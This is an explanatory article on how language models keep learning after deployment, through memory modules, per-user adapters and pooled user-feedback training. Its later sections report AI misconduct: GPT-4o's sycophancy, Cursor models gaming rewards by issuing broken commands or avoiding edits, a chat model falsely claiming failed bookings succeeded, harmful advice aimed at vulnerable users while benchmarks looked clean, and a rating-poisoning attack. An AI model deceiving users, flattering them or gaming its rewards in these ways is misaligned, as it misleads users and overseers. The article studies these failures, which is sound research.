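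If Monday's session makes harmful updates to the memory and the operator finds the problem on Friday, subtracting those updates won't cleanly undo them. Restoring a copy saved before Monday's session removes the harm but also loses the useful work from Tuesday onwards. The operator can recover that work by running the later conversations through the restored memory, but this requires keeping the full text of those conversations and a saved state from before each session.

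### A memory that survives a cleared context

An arithmetic experiment in *Consolidator* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of carrying a memory over. A network with 30 million parameters receives two blocks of examples. The first demonstrates a rule such as y = (x + 3) mod 10, and the second demonstrates the same kind of rule with different numbers. Both blocks use the same memory address, so the second rule has to replace the first. After each block, the network adds its short-term memory to a long-term memory, then clears the short-term memory and the attention record. Finally, it has to answer a new question about the second rule from the long-term memory alone.

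This memory stores angles, and all the network's weights stay fixed while it answers. Adding the short-term memory unchanged worked after the first block, with 86.9% of answers correct. After the second block, accuracy on the new rule fell to 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the sum of two stored rules matches neither. If one rule left an angle of 60 degrees and the other 90, the memory would contain 150.

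Goo and colleagues then trained a small transformation of about 12,000 parameters that alters the short-term memory before the network adds it. With this transformation, accuracy on the second rule rose to 87.0%. Recall of the first rule after the first block fell to 50.5%, probably because the training rewarded only the final answer.

The old memory also influences where new content goes, because in the full design the network uses its long-term memory to choose the slots for later reading and writing. When the group removed this influence but still let the network read the memory, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 44.4%. The dependence is useful here, but faulty old content could also misdirect new entries. In another control, the group gave the network a memory built from different numbers under the same address, and accuracy dropped to near chance. The equivalent mistake in a service would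 be loading the wrong user's memory.

Both blocks teach the same kind of rule at the same address, so the task measures whether a memory can be revised, not how it affects a later session on another subject. Goo and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and make no claim about natural language or continual learning.

### Six tasks in one set of weights

A larger experiment stores the new knowledge in the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from models whose developers have compressed each weight to 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so a range of values rounds to the same code. If every value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, an update can move the weight to 0.23 without changing the published file. The method confines updates to these ranges and stores the updates in a separate file, so deleting that file restores the released model exactly.

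The starting weights are thus safe, but the model can still forget what it learned in earlier updates. After five further updates, it retained 19.3% of what it had learned in the first task. When each new update also replayed a sample of the earlier material, it retained 84.8%. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on all 3,000 facts together, and it recalled 61.2% of them. A model that learned the facts in sequence recalled 31.0% with replay and roughly 12% without it.

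Rehearsal therefore recovered much of what later updates had erased, but recall still fell by half when the facts were learned in turn. Rehearsal also requires the operator to keep old material. If that material includes a harmful session, each rehearsal trains the module on it again. When a user asks for something to be forgotten, the operator has to remove it from the rehearsal set as well as from the weights.

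The room for updates also runs out. Liu and colleagues estimate that a series of updates can hold about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much in total as the first task. To make more room, the operator can round the updated weights to 4 bits again and issue the result as a new version. After that, deleting the update file returns the model only to the new version, so the operator needs the original file to undo all the updates.

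In two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues combined rehearsal with a new version after every second task. The model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but it became worse at learning new ones. Its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 over the other.

The model also got worse at questions unrelated to what it had been taught. Over a cycle of six tasks, its scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general tests and by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion. The first task accounted for 8.2 of those 13.7 points. An operator who checked only whether the model remembered what it had been taught would have missed these losses. The figures come from the group's own technical report.

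### Agents that keep their files

An agent can also carry experience over without changing any weights. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation history, code and results from one problem to the next, and in the other it started each problem with an empty workspace. The table gives the advantage of carrying this material over, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The search score averages the best result so far over the 30 minutes, so it rewards finding a good solution early.

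| Agent | Gain in search score | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their files, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. The average lead fell from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit to 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from a faster start. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier. Keeping the files is therefore most useful when time is short. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and in three repeats with GPT-5.6-Sol the search gain varied by up to 7.1 points, so the smallest gains in the table could be chance.

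Some of the lessons the agents carried over were wrong for the new problem. Qin and colleagues describe agents that applied an earlier finding too broadly and then searched only among solutions that fitted it. In a separate test, each agent started afresh but received written summaries of earlier experiments. Some very specific summaries led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, summaries from an unrelated series improved the final result about as much as relevant ones, which suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from knowledge of the earlier problems.

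Qin and colleagues recommend testing safeguards such as recording where each lesson came from and when it applies. They warn that a misleading file planted by someone could affect many later tasks, but they did not test this. An operator can find a wrong lesson in a file and delete it, provided the agent hasn't already copied it into its code or other notes. A memory module has no such entry to delete, so the operator would have to work out which session caused the problem by comparing saved copies of the weights.

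## How far does change build up in an adapter kept for one user?

An operator can also use an adapter to store what a model learns about one person, so any change builds up in one small file.

### One frozen model and many small files

In a LoRA adapter, the two thin matrices A and B work alongside the frozen matrix W:

y = Wx + sBAx

Here x is the input, y is the output and s is a fixed scale. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, half in the 8 rows of A and half in the 8 columns of B. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B maps them to the 4,096 outputs.

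An adapter usually covers many matrices. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, tested adapters with 4.19 million weights per user on Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. That is the total for rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers (64 × 65,536). At 16 bits per weight, one user's adapter takes 8.4 megabytes, while a private copy of the whole model would take more than 13 gigabytes.

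The server therefore needs only one copy of W. For each request, it computes Wx with the shared weights and adds sBAx from the sender's adapter, so it can process requests from many users together. Adding sBA to W in advance would save a little computation, but the merged matrix would serve only one user.

The rank limits the adapter to changing a matrix's output in eight directions at any one time. It doesn't limit how far the output moves in those directions, and repeated training can keep enlarging A and B. The file also stays the same size however much the user writes, so new and old material have to share the same parameters.

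### Training on the user's history

The most direct way to make such an adapter is to fine-tune it on what the user has written. OPPU ("one PEFT per user", where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning) freezes a model already trained on the task, then trains a separate LoRA adapter on each user's past inputs and outputs.

When new material arrives, the operator can train a fresh adapter on the whole history. This keeps successive updates from accumulating, but the computation required grows with the length of the history. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at 20,000 tokens, retraining takes more than 100 times as much computation as the paper's own method. The operator can instead continue training the old adapter, which takes less computation.

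In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured what happens as an adapter keeps learning. They sorted the work of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers by date and divided each person's history into five periods. After training on the early part of a period, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was tested on writing the abstracts or reviews that came next. The table gives the results for abstracts in ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the person's own text.

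| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
| OPPU, current period only | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.318 |
| OPPU, accumulating stream | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 |
| EWC-LoRA | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.328 | 0.323 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.351 |

The adapter that learned from the accumulating stream got worse in every period and ended below the model without an adapter. This counts as collapse under the definition used for image classifiers, although the drop was gradual and much smaller than in those classifiers. An adapter trained only on the current period kept its lead, so the operator would have done better to train a new adapter each period. EWC-LoRA, which penalises changes to important weights much as EATA does, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

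The pattern doesn't hold for product reviews, where the adapter trained on the accumulating stream still scored slightly above the untuned model in the last period (0.306 versus 0.303). The difference between tasks may have to do with how much people's writing changes. From the first period to the last, the content of the abstracts shifted about seven times as far as random variation within one person's work would explain, compared with four times for the reviews.

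### Training only on what is new

SPRInG, Kim and Kim's own method, continues from the previous adapter but trains it on only 30% of the new interactions. It chooses those with the highest value of

score = [log p(base) − log p(adapter)] + α log p(base)

where p(base) and p(adapter) are the probabilities that the model gives to the user's text without and with the adapter, the logarithms are averages per token, and α is 1. The bracket is high for text that the adapter has not yet learned to predict, and the last term rejects text that is merely garbled.

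Suppose an abstract has a log-probability of −2 without the adapter and −2.5 with it. Its score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If the adapter already fit the style and raised the log-probability to −1.5, the score would be −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, so the unfamiliar abstract ranks higher. Garbled text with log-probabilities of −8 and −8.5 is just as unfamiliar but scores 0.5 − 8 = −7.5.

On abstracts, an adapter trained on the selected 30% of texts averaged 0.324, and one trained on all of them averaged 0.300. A random 30% gave 0.312, so half of the gain came from training on less. On reviews, selection made almost no difference, with 0.313 for the selected texts and 0.312 for random ones.

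The complete SPRInG method also keeps up to 50 past interactions per user as text, favouring those the adapter still predicts poorly after training. When a new request resembles some of them, it computes its predictions with and without the saved texts and averages the two. This raised the score on abstracts from 0.324 to 0.350, so SPRInG's stability in the table comes as much from stored text as from better updates.

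### Generating the adapter from a compact state

WASP avoids training for each user altogether. A second network, called a hypernetwork because its output is the weights of another network, reads a user's new interactions and produces a rank-8 adapter in a single pass. Between updates, the system keeps a fixed-size state Z for each user, made up of one vector for every row of A and every column of B. Before the hypernetwork reads the next batch, it sets the state to

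Z(t) = (1 − Λ)Z(0) + ΛZ(t−1)

where Z(0) is a starting state shared by all users, Z(t−1) is this user's state after the previous update, and Λ is a gate whose values the hypernetwork learns in training. Subtracting Z(0) from both sides gives

Z(t) − Z(0) = Λ[Z(t−1) − Z(0)]

Each update therefore begins by multiplying everything stored in the state about the user by Λ. If nothing in later messages reinforced a preference, a fraction Λⁿ of it would remain after n updates. Half would be gone after about seven updates with Λ = 0.9, or 69 with Λ = 0.99. The gate can differ between parts of the state, so some preferences may fade much faster than others. These figures cover only the carry rule. The hypernetwork can also strengthen or overwrite a preference when it processes new messages.

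The gate works like a partial reset because it pulls the state towards its learned starting point, as gradual restoration does for image classifiers. The decay in Titans instead pulls memory weights towards zero.

WASP doesn't update after every batch of messages. It keeps a running total of surprise,

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + u(t))

where u(t) compares the adapter's loss on the new messages with the loss of the model without it, and is higher when the adapter does relatively worse. Once S reaches a threshold h, the hypernetwork processes all the waiting messages and S returns to zero. With h = 0.25 and surprises of 0.1, −0.05 and 0.2, the total goes from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.25, and the third batch triggers an update.

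How long a preference lasts depends on the number of updates rather than on elapsed time. An adapter can stay unchanged for months while the user's messages keep matching it. If the user then takes up several new subjects in a week, the resulting updates may weaken old preferences that the new messages never mention.

Xie and colleagues tested this with invented film fans who liked or disliked four genres. After one batch of new ratings, WASP followed every reversed preference and kept 99.7% of the preferences that the batch didn't mention. OPPU got 51% of the reversed preferences right, no better than guessing. The test covers only one revision, and it favours WASP, whose hypernetwork trained on 96,000 similar episodes. On real reviews and abstracts, WASP's lead over an adapter generated only once generally grew over up to 16 more batches, each with up to eight texts.

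### How personal is a personal adapter?

Xie and colleagues also compared separate adapters with a single adapter trained on everyone's data. The table gives average accuracy on three classification tasks: predicting which paper an author will cite, sorting news articles and tagging films. The version of WASP in the table generates its adapter once and does not update it.

| Method | Typical users | Users least like those in training |
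|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.557 | 0.561 |
| One shared adapter | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| Separate adapters (OPPU) | 0.648 | 0.596 |
| WASP | 0.742 | 0.702 |

Separate adapters beat the shared one by about four points on average for typical users, but the whole lead came from news articles, where separate adapters had an accuracy of 0.860 and the shared adapter 0.712. The shared adapter was slightly better on the other two tasks. For unusual users, the average lead disappeared. Much of the gain from tuning on user data therefore isn't specific to one user.

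WASP's results show that a user's history contains more useful information than OPPU extracts. WASP's hypernetwork has learned from thousands of other people how a history relates to later choices, whereas OPPU must learn this from one person's texts. The advantage is largest in classification. In text generation, WASP averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 0.370 for typical users, compared with 0.363 for the shared adapter.

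Sui and colleagues looked for common structure in separately trained OPPU adapters. They found the 32 output directions that best described the changes in one group of users' adapters, then measured how much of the change in other users' adapters lay along them. These directions, 0.8% of the total, accounted for 54.1% to 67.9% of the squared size of the other users' changes, compared with 0.78% for random directions.

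Some of this overlap may arise whenever an adapter learns this kind of task, rather than from similarity between people. Directions learned from random groupings of the same size also captured a substantial share, though those learned from real users captured 14 to 21 points more.

Two users can also share a direction but have opposite preferences along it. If one prefers long answers and the other short ones, their adapters may change the same output by opposite amounts. Sui and colleagues ranked shared directions by how much they helped on each request. On two tasks, the average correlations between rankings were only 0.008 and 0.059 across users, compared with 0.145 and 0.400 within one user. Averaging the adapters of many users could therefore cancel real preferences.

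LINEUP keeps a shared bank of small components, selects from it using the user's history and the current request, and trains only eight numbers per user. In the paper that introduced it, LINEUP scored higher than OPPU on all six tasks. For 1,024 users, it would need about 151 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU. So few trained numbers also leave less room for change to build up, but the user's history still influences which shared components the model uses.

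### What deleting an adapter removes

A separate adapter confines change to one user because training it doesn't alter W and the server applies it only to that user's requests. Even if the adapter deteriorates for a year, other users' answers don't change. Deleting the adapter file is a full reset because it removes sBAx from the formula and restores the shared model exactly.

A reset is complete only if the operator deletes everything that could restore the change. WASP can regenerate an adapter from the saved state Z, SPRInG keeps its 50 past interactions separately, and anyone who has the user's history can retrain a similar OPPU adapter.

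Containment also fails if anything from the adapter reaches shared weights. Some methods build new users' adapters from pieces of existing ones, so a piece of one person's adapter may stay in use after that person deletes the original. Similarly, a new user's history will change a hypernetwork or a bank of shared components if the operator includes it in the next round of training, though it doesn't change them during use.

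Even perfectly confining an adapter to one user protects only the model's other users. If the adapter makes the model willing to help with fraud, that user can defraud people who never used the service.

### A loop that runs through the user

An adapter shapes the model's replies, the replies influence what the user writes next, and the next update trains the adapter on those messages. An invented example shows how this can amplify a preference. Suppose a user leans towards an opinion with a strength of 1 and the adapter starts at 0. When the adapter's lean is a, the user writes with a lean of 1 + ca, where c measures how strongly the replies influence the user. Each update moves the adapter's lean halfway towards the lean of the user's latest messages.

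The adapter stops changing when a = 1 + ca, so for c below 1 it settles at

a = 1/(1 − c)

If the replies have no influence, the adapter settles at 1 and matches the user. With c = 0.5, both settle at 2, twice the user's original leaning. With c = 1 or more, they never settle. Smaller updates would slow the process but lead to the same result.

If a rule shrank the adapter by 10% after each update, the adapter would settle at 1.38 instead of 2 when c is 0.5, and at 4.5 instead of growing without limit when c is 1. With no influence, however, it would reach only 0.82, so it would always understate a genuine preference. A gate like WASP's might have a similar effect, although its state is far more complicated than one number.

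The long experiments with real users' texts can't show whether this happens. Kim and Kim, and Xie and colleagues, used abstracts and reviews that people had written without seeing the model's replies, so c was zero by design. Both studies measured how well an adapter follows a person who changes independently of it. Kim and Kim warn that repeatedly optimising for a user's current views could create echo chambers, but they present this as a risk, not a finding.

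The claim that an adapter will increasingly agree with its user is therefore inferred from the structure of the loop. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* gives it some indirect support by warning about feedback that rewards a trait, since people may well reward agreement. To measure the effect, an operator could let some users' adapters keep learning for several months, freeze the others, and compare both groups' replies to a fixed reference set.

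WASP's surprise trigger would not detect a user gradually adopting the opinions or phrasing in the adapter's output. The adapter would predict that user's messages better, so surprise would fall, just as it does when the adapter correctly learns a stable preference.

The choice of training text also matters. In these benchmarks, an adapter trains on outputs the person wrote. In a chat service, most outputs come from the model, so an operator who trained on them the same way would recreate the closed loop that damaged the models in the KAUST study. Training only on the user's messages avoids this, but those messages may still echo the model's earlier replies.

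### Harmless data can weaken refusals

An adapter can also become less safe without any feedback from the user. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) covers the case where a customer uploads data and a provider uses it to tune a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Alssum, Itani and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse such requests, then tuned it with rank-8 adapters on harmless data from school mathematics, film-review sentiment or programming.

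The table shows the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that the tuned model answered. The model's score on the customer's task is in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
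| LwF | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| EWC | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |

After ordinary tuning on mathematics, the model answered two thirds of the harmful requests. The damage depended heavily on the task, so a provider can't predict it just by checking that the data are harmless. Alssum and colleagues treat the damage as catastrophic forgetting, in which the model forgets how to refuse.

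DER (dark experience replay) prevents most of this by mixing stored safety examples into the training. For each one, the provider saves the raw scores z that the safe model gave to the possible next tokens. The training loss is then

loss on the customer's data + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the tuned model's current scores on the stored request x and λ sets the strength of the second term. The safety examples amounted to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 for mathematics. A-GEM uses similar examples differently. When a training step would raise the loss on them, it removes the part of the step that points in the harmful direction.

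LwF needs no stored examples because it keeps the model's internal signals on the customer's data close to those of the safe model. EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for refusing, left an attack success rate of 44.8% on mathematics and cut the programming score by more than half. Keeping important weights near their starting values was therefore a poor substitute for training on refusals.

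The methods differ more when some of the customer's data are harmful. With 10% harmful examples, DER kept the attack success rate between 1.7% and 5.9%, while under A-GEM it rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%. LwF did well at 10% but failed at 20%, where the model tuned on mathematics answered 55.6% of harmful requests.

Replay made the models less useful because they refused more harmless requests. In the runs with 10% harmful data, models tuned with DER refused 9% to 16% of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, compared with about 1% after ordinary tuning and at most 3% with LwF. Llama-2-7B had learned to refuse from only 10,000 examples, so its refusals may have been more fragile than those of a commercial assistant.

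A customer's model in this study goes through one round of tuning, whereas a personal adapter goes through many. The nearest evidence on repeated updates is *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), in which Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn. The models' attack success rates averaged 36.7%, 44.2% and 16.6% over the stages. The rates varied widely from stage to stage, and the averages don't show whether the damage grew with each update or came mainly from one dataset.

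Their remedy is to leave out the training examples with the largest gradients. Many of these have very short answers, which clash with the longer replies the model has learned to give. Keeping only the 20% of examples closest to the median gradient lowered the rates to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. Training on a random 20% gave rates of 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so using less data explains only part of the improvement. The filter needs no safety examples but adds about 51% to the computation.

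This result could conflict with the way SPRInG selects its data. SPRInG favors text that the adapter predicts poorly, and such text often produces large gradients. It also favors text that is plausible under the original model, which may offset this, but an operator who trains mainly on surprising interactions should test refusals after each update.

Limiting how far the weights move may not be enough, because a layer's output also depends on the signals it receives from earlier layers. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts weight changes and internal signals together.

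Replay would be simple to add to OPPU or SPRInG, since the provider could include the same few hundred safety examples in every user's training. WASP has no per-user training step, so the provider would have to train its hypernetwork to produce adapters that preserve refusals, then check that it still does so for users whose histories differ from those in its training data.

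## What happens when updates from many users are pooled?

A company that wants its model to learn from all its users has to change the weights they share. One person's habits then have little effect on the result, but any fault that training introduces reaches every user with the next release.

### Two ways to pool

Federated averaging combines updates that users' devices compute separately. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, where typed text and photographs make good training data but are often too private to upload. Each round has three steps:

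1. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them its current weights, w(t).
2. Each device k takes gradient steps on its own n(k) examples and returns the resulting weights, w(k, t+1).
3. The server averages the returned weights in proportion to the number of examples behind them.

With n as the total number of examples, the new shared model is

w(t+1) = Σ (n(k)/n) w(k, t+1)

Suppose three devices hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. One weight starts at 1.0 on every device, and after local training it is 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 respectively. Averaging these values in proportion to the number of examples gives 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the device with 600 examples counts six times as much as the one with 100.

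If every device takes a single step on all its data, averaging the resulting weights is equivalent to taking one gradient step on everyone's combined data. McMahan and colleagues let devices take many steps between rounds, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging works because all the devices start each round from the same weights. When the group averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was poor if the networks had started from different random weights, but had a lower loss than either network if they had started from the same weights.

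The other route is to collect interactions on a central server, train one model on them and release it again. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as a loop. The deployed model produces records of its work, the server extracts lessons from them and trains the lessons into the weights, and the new version is deployed to produce more records. Central training lets the operator read and filter the data first. In federated averaging, the raw data stay on the devices, so the operator can inspect only the returned weights.

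In both routes, a user's messages affect the weights only when a later version comes out, perhaps hours or months afterwards, whereas TTT-E2E changes weights in the middle of an answer. The delay lets the operator test each version before anyone uses it. But the change is then part of the slow weights, so the operator can remove it only by restoring an earlier version of the model.

### Quirks average out and shared biases add up

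An invented example shows what averaging keeps. In each round, every user's data push some weight by a shared part of 0.01, the same for everyone, and by an individual part that varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. After T rounds the shared parts add up to 0.01T. The random parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of T, and averaging over N users divides it by the square root of N:

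typical individual shift = √(T/N)

After 100 rounds the results are:

| Model | Shift from the shared part | Typical shift from the individual part |
|---|---|---|
| Private adapter | 1 | 10 |
| Model pooled over 10,000 users | 1 | 0.1 |

In a private adapter, individual variation is ten times as large as the shared bias and hides it. Pooling leaves the bias the same size but removes nearly all the individual variation, so in the pooled model the bias is ten times as large as the variation that remains. All 10,000 users receive that bias.

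The example favors pooling because it draws each user's individual part afresh in every round, whereas real habits persist. If each user pushed the same way every time, the private adapter would shift by about 100 and the pooled model by about 1, which is as much as the pooled model shifts from the shared part. A minority of users can also outweigh the shared part. If 200 of the 10,000 users push by 1 in the same direction and the others are neutral, the average moves by 0.02 per round, or 2 after 100 rounds.

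Many people share a bias toward answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's view even when the view is wrong. In RLHF, a developer fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with a high reward.

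Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose the agreeable answer over the accurate one 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this preference into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Training with the usual penalty for departing from the original model multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Ratings from a million more people would only make the 55% estimate more precise. The paper proves that sycophancy grows when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers.

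### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

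The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It calls its later account an early assessment and reports no training run without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

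The checks before release also relied on users' approval. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such a test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences, so it is likely to favour the same agreeable answers that the training rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since promised to add one, to offer some versions to volunteers first, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

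### New versions every few hours

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Cursor, a code editor, updates its Tab model much more often. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject.

A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

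0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so making it pays only when p is above 25%. The training method, a policy gradient, makes actions with a high reward more likely and those with a low reward less likely. The estimate is valid only for actions that come from the model in training, so after each update Cursor needs reactions to the new version. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

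Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

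Training on live use also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what the developer wanted:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Training then favoured broken commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because these avoided a negative reward. The company now counts broken commands as failures.
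- Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits, and would have edited less and less if the company had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with when users are real rather than simulated, because people trying to finish their work will object. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when it is wrong, but less so for flattery, which people reward.

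A short cycle also leaves little time for slow problems to appear. OpenAI needed about two days of public use to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. Cursor's schedule allows nine more versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. If the ninth were faulty, the company would have to work out which earlier version was safe to restore. At the same pace, the 100 rounds in the invented example would take three weeks.

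*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar hack in a chat product. Its developers trained models to earn more "love" reactions and tested three variants, each on at least a million prompts from real users. Variants received more "love" reactions when their training put more weight on predicted reactions. But the most strongly optimised variant also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because users tend to respond to warm goodbyes with a "love" reaction.

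### When users can't see the outcome

Ratings are least reliable when the person giving them doesn't know what happened. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on positive and negative ratings of its latest answers. In one setting, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model received. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

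*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows that a few misread reactions can ruin a model. The study pooled no updates, since each small model had an adapter for one simulated user, but the misreading it describes would recur across users. A 0.6-billion-parameter model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on separate tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

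In another set of runs, the judge was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. It mistook some polite farewells for praise, as when a shopper thanked the assistant for trying and left with nothing. In three of five runs, one to three lessons from such mistakes on the first night cut the score to 3 or less, and it never recovered. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22 because, although nearly all their lessons were correct, correct lessons had become too scarce to maintain the skill.

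Pooling might well help with both of these problems. Among lessons from thousands of users, three bad ones would hardly matter, and there would be plenty of good ones. Pooling would not help in Kongsilp's other test, on customer-service tasks where the customer cannot see the company's database. The judge classified the customers' reactions correctly in that test, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the agent. Pooling lessons from more customers who can't see the database would add more failed attempts of this kind.

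### One model can treat users differently

The averaging example follows a single weight, but a network with billions of weights can respond differently to different people. Williams and colleagues tested the consequences in therapy-like conversations in which a simulated user described a harmful temptation. Most users rated sound advice highly. A minority, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when the model encouraged them to give in.

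Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the shared model learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Pooling did not average away the minority's influence, because the two groups' ratings applied to different inputs and so didn't conflict. The model could earn the highest reward by satisfying both groups. It also behaved this way when it wasn't explicitly told that a user was gullible.

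Standard tests missed the change. With 2% susceptible users, the trained model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. The group tried two remedies:

- Mixing in safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
- A second model that removed harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

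All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training on ratings can produce, not how often it does so in commercial products. Similar behaviour did emerge in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### A few people's ratings can reach everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines users who, unlike the susceptible users in that study, want to harm others. The attacker can only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. If the provider then trains on everyone's ratings, the attacker's ratings can change what the model tells other people.

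In one experiment, an attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from ordinary feedback. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal in a two-option question 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a provider who checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

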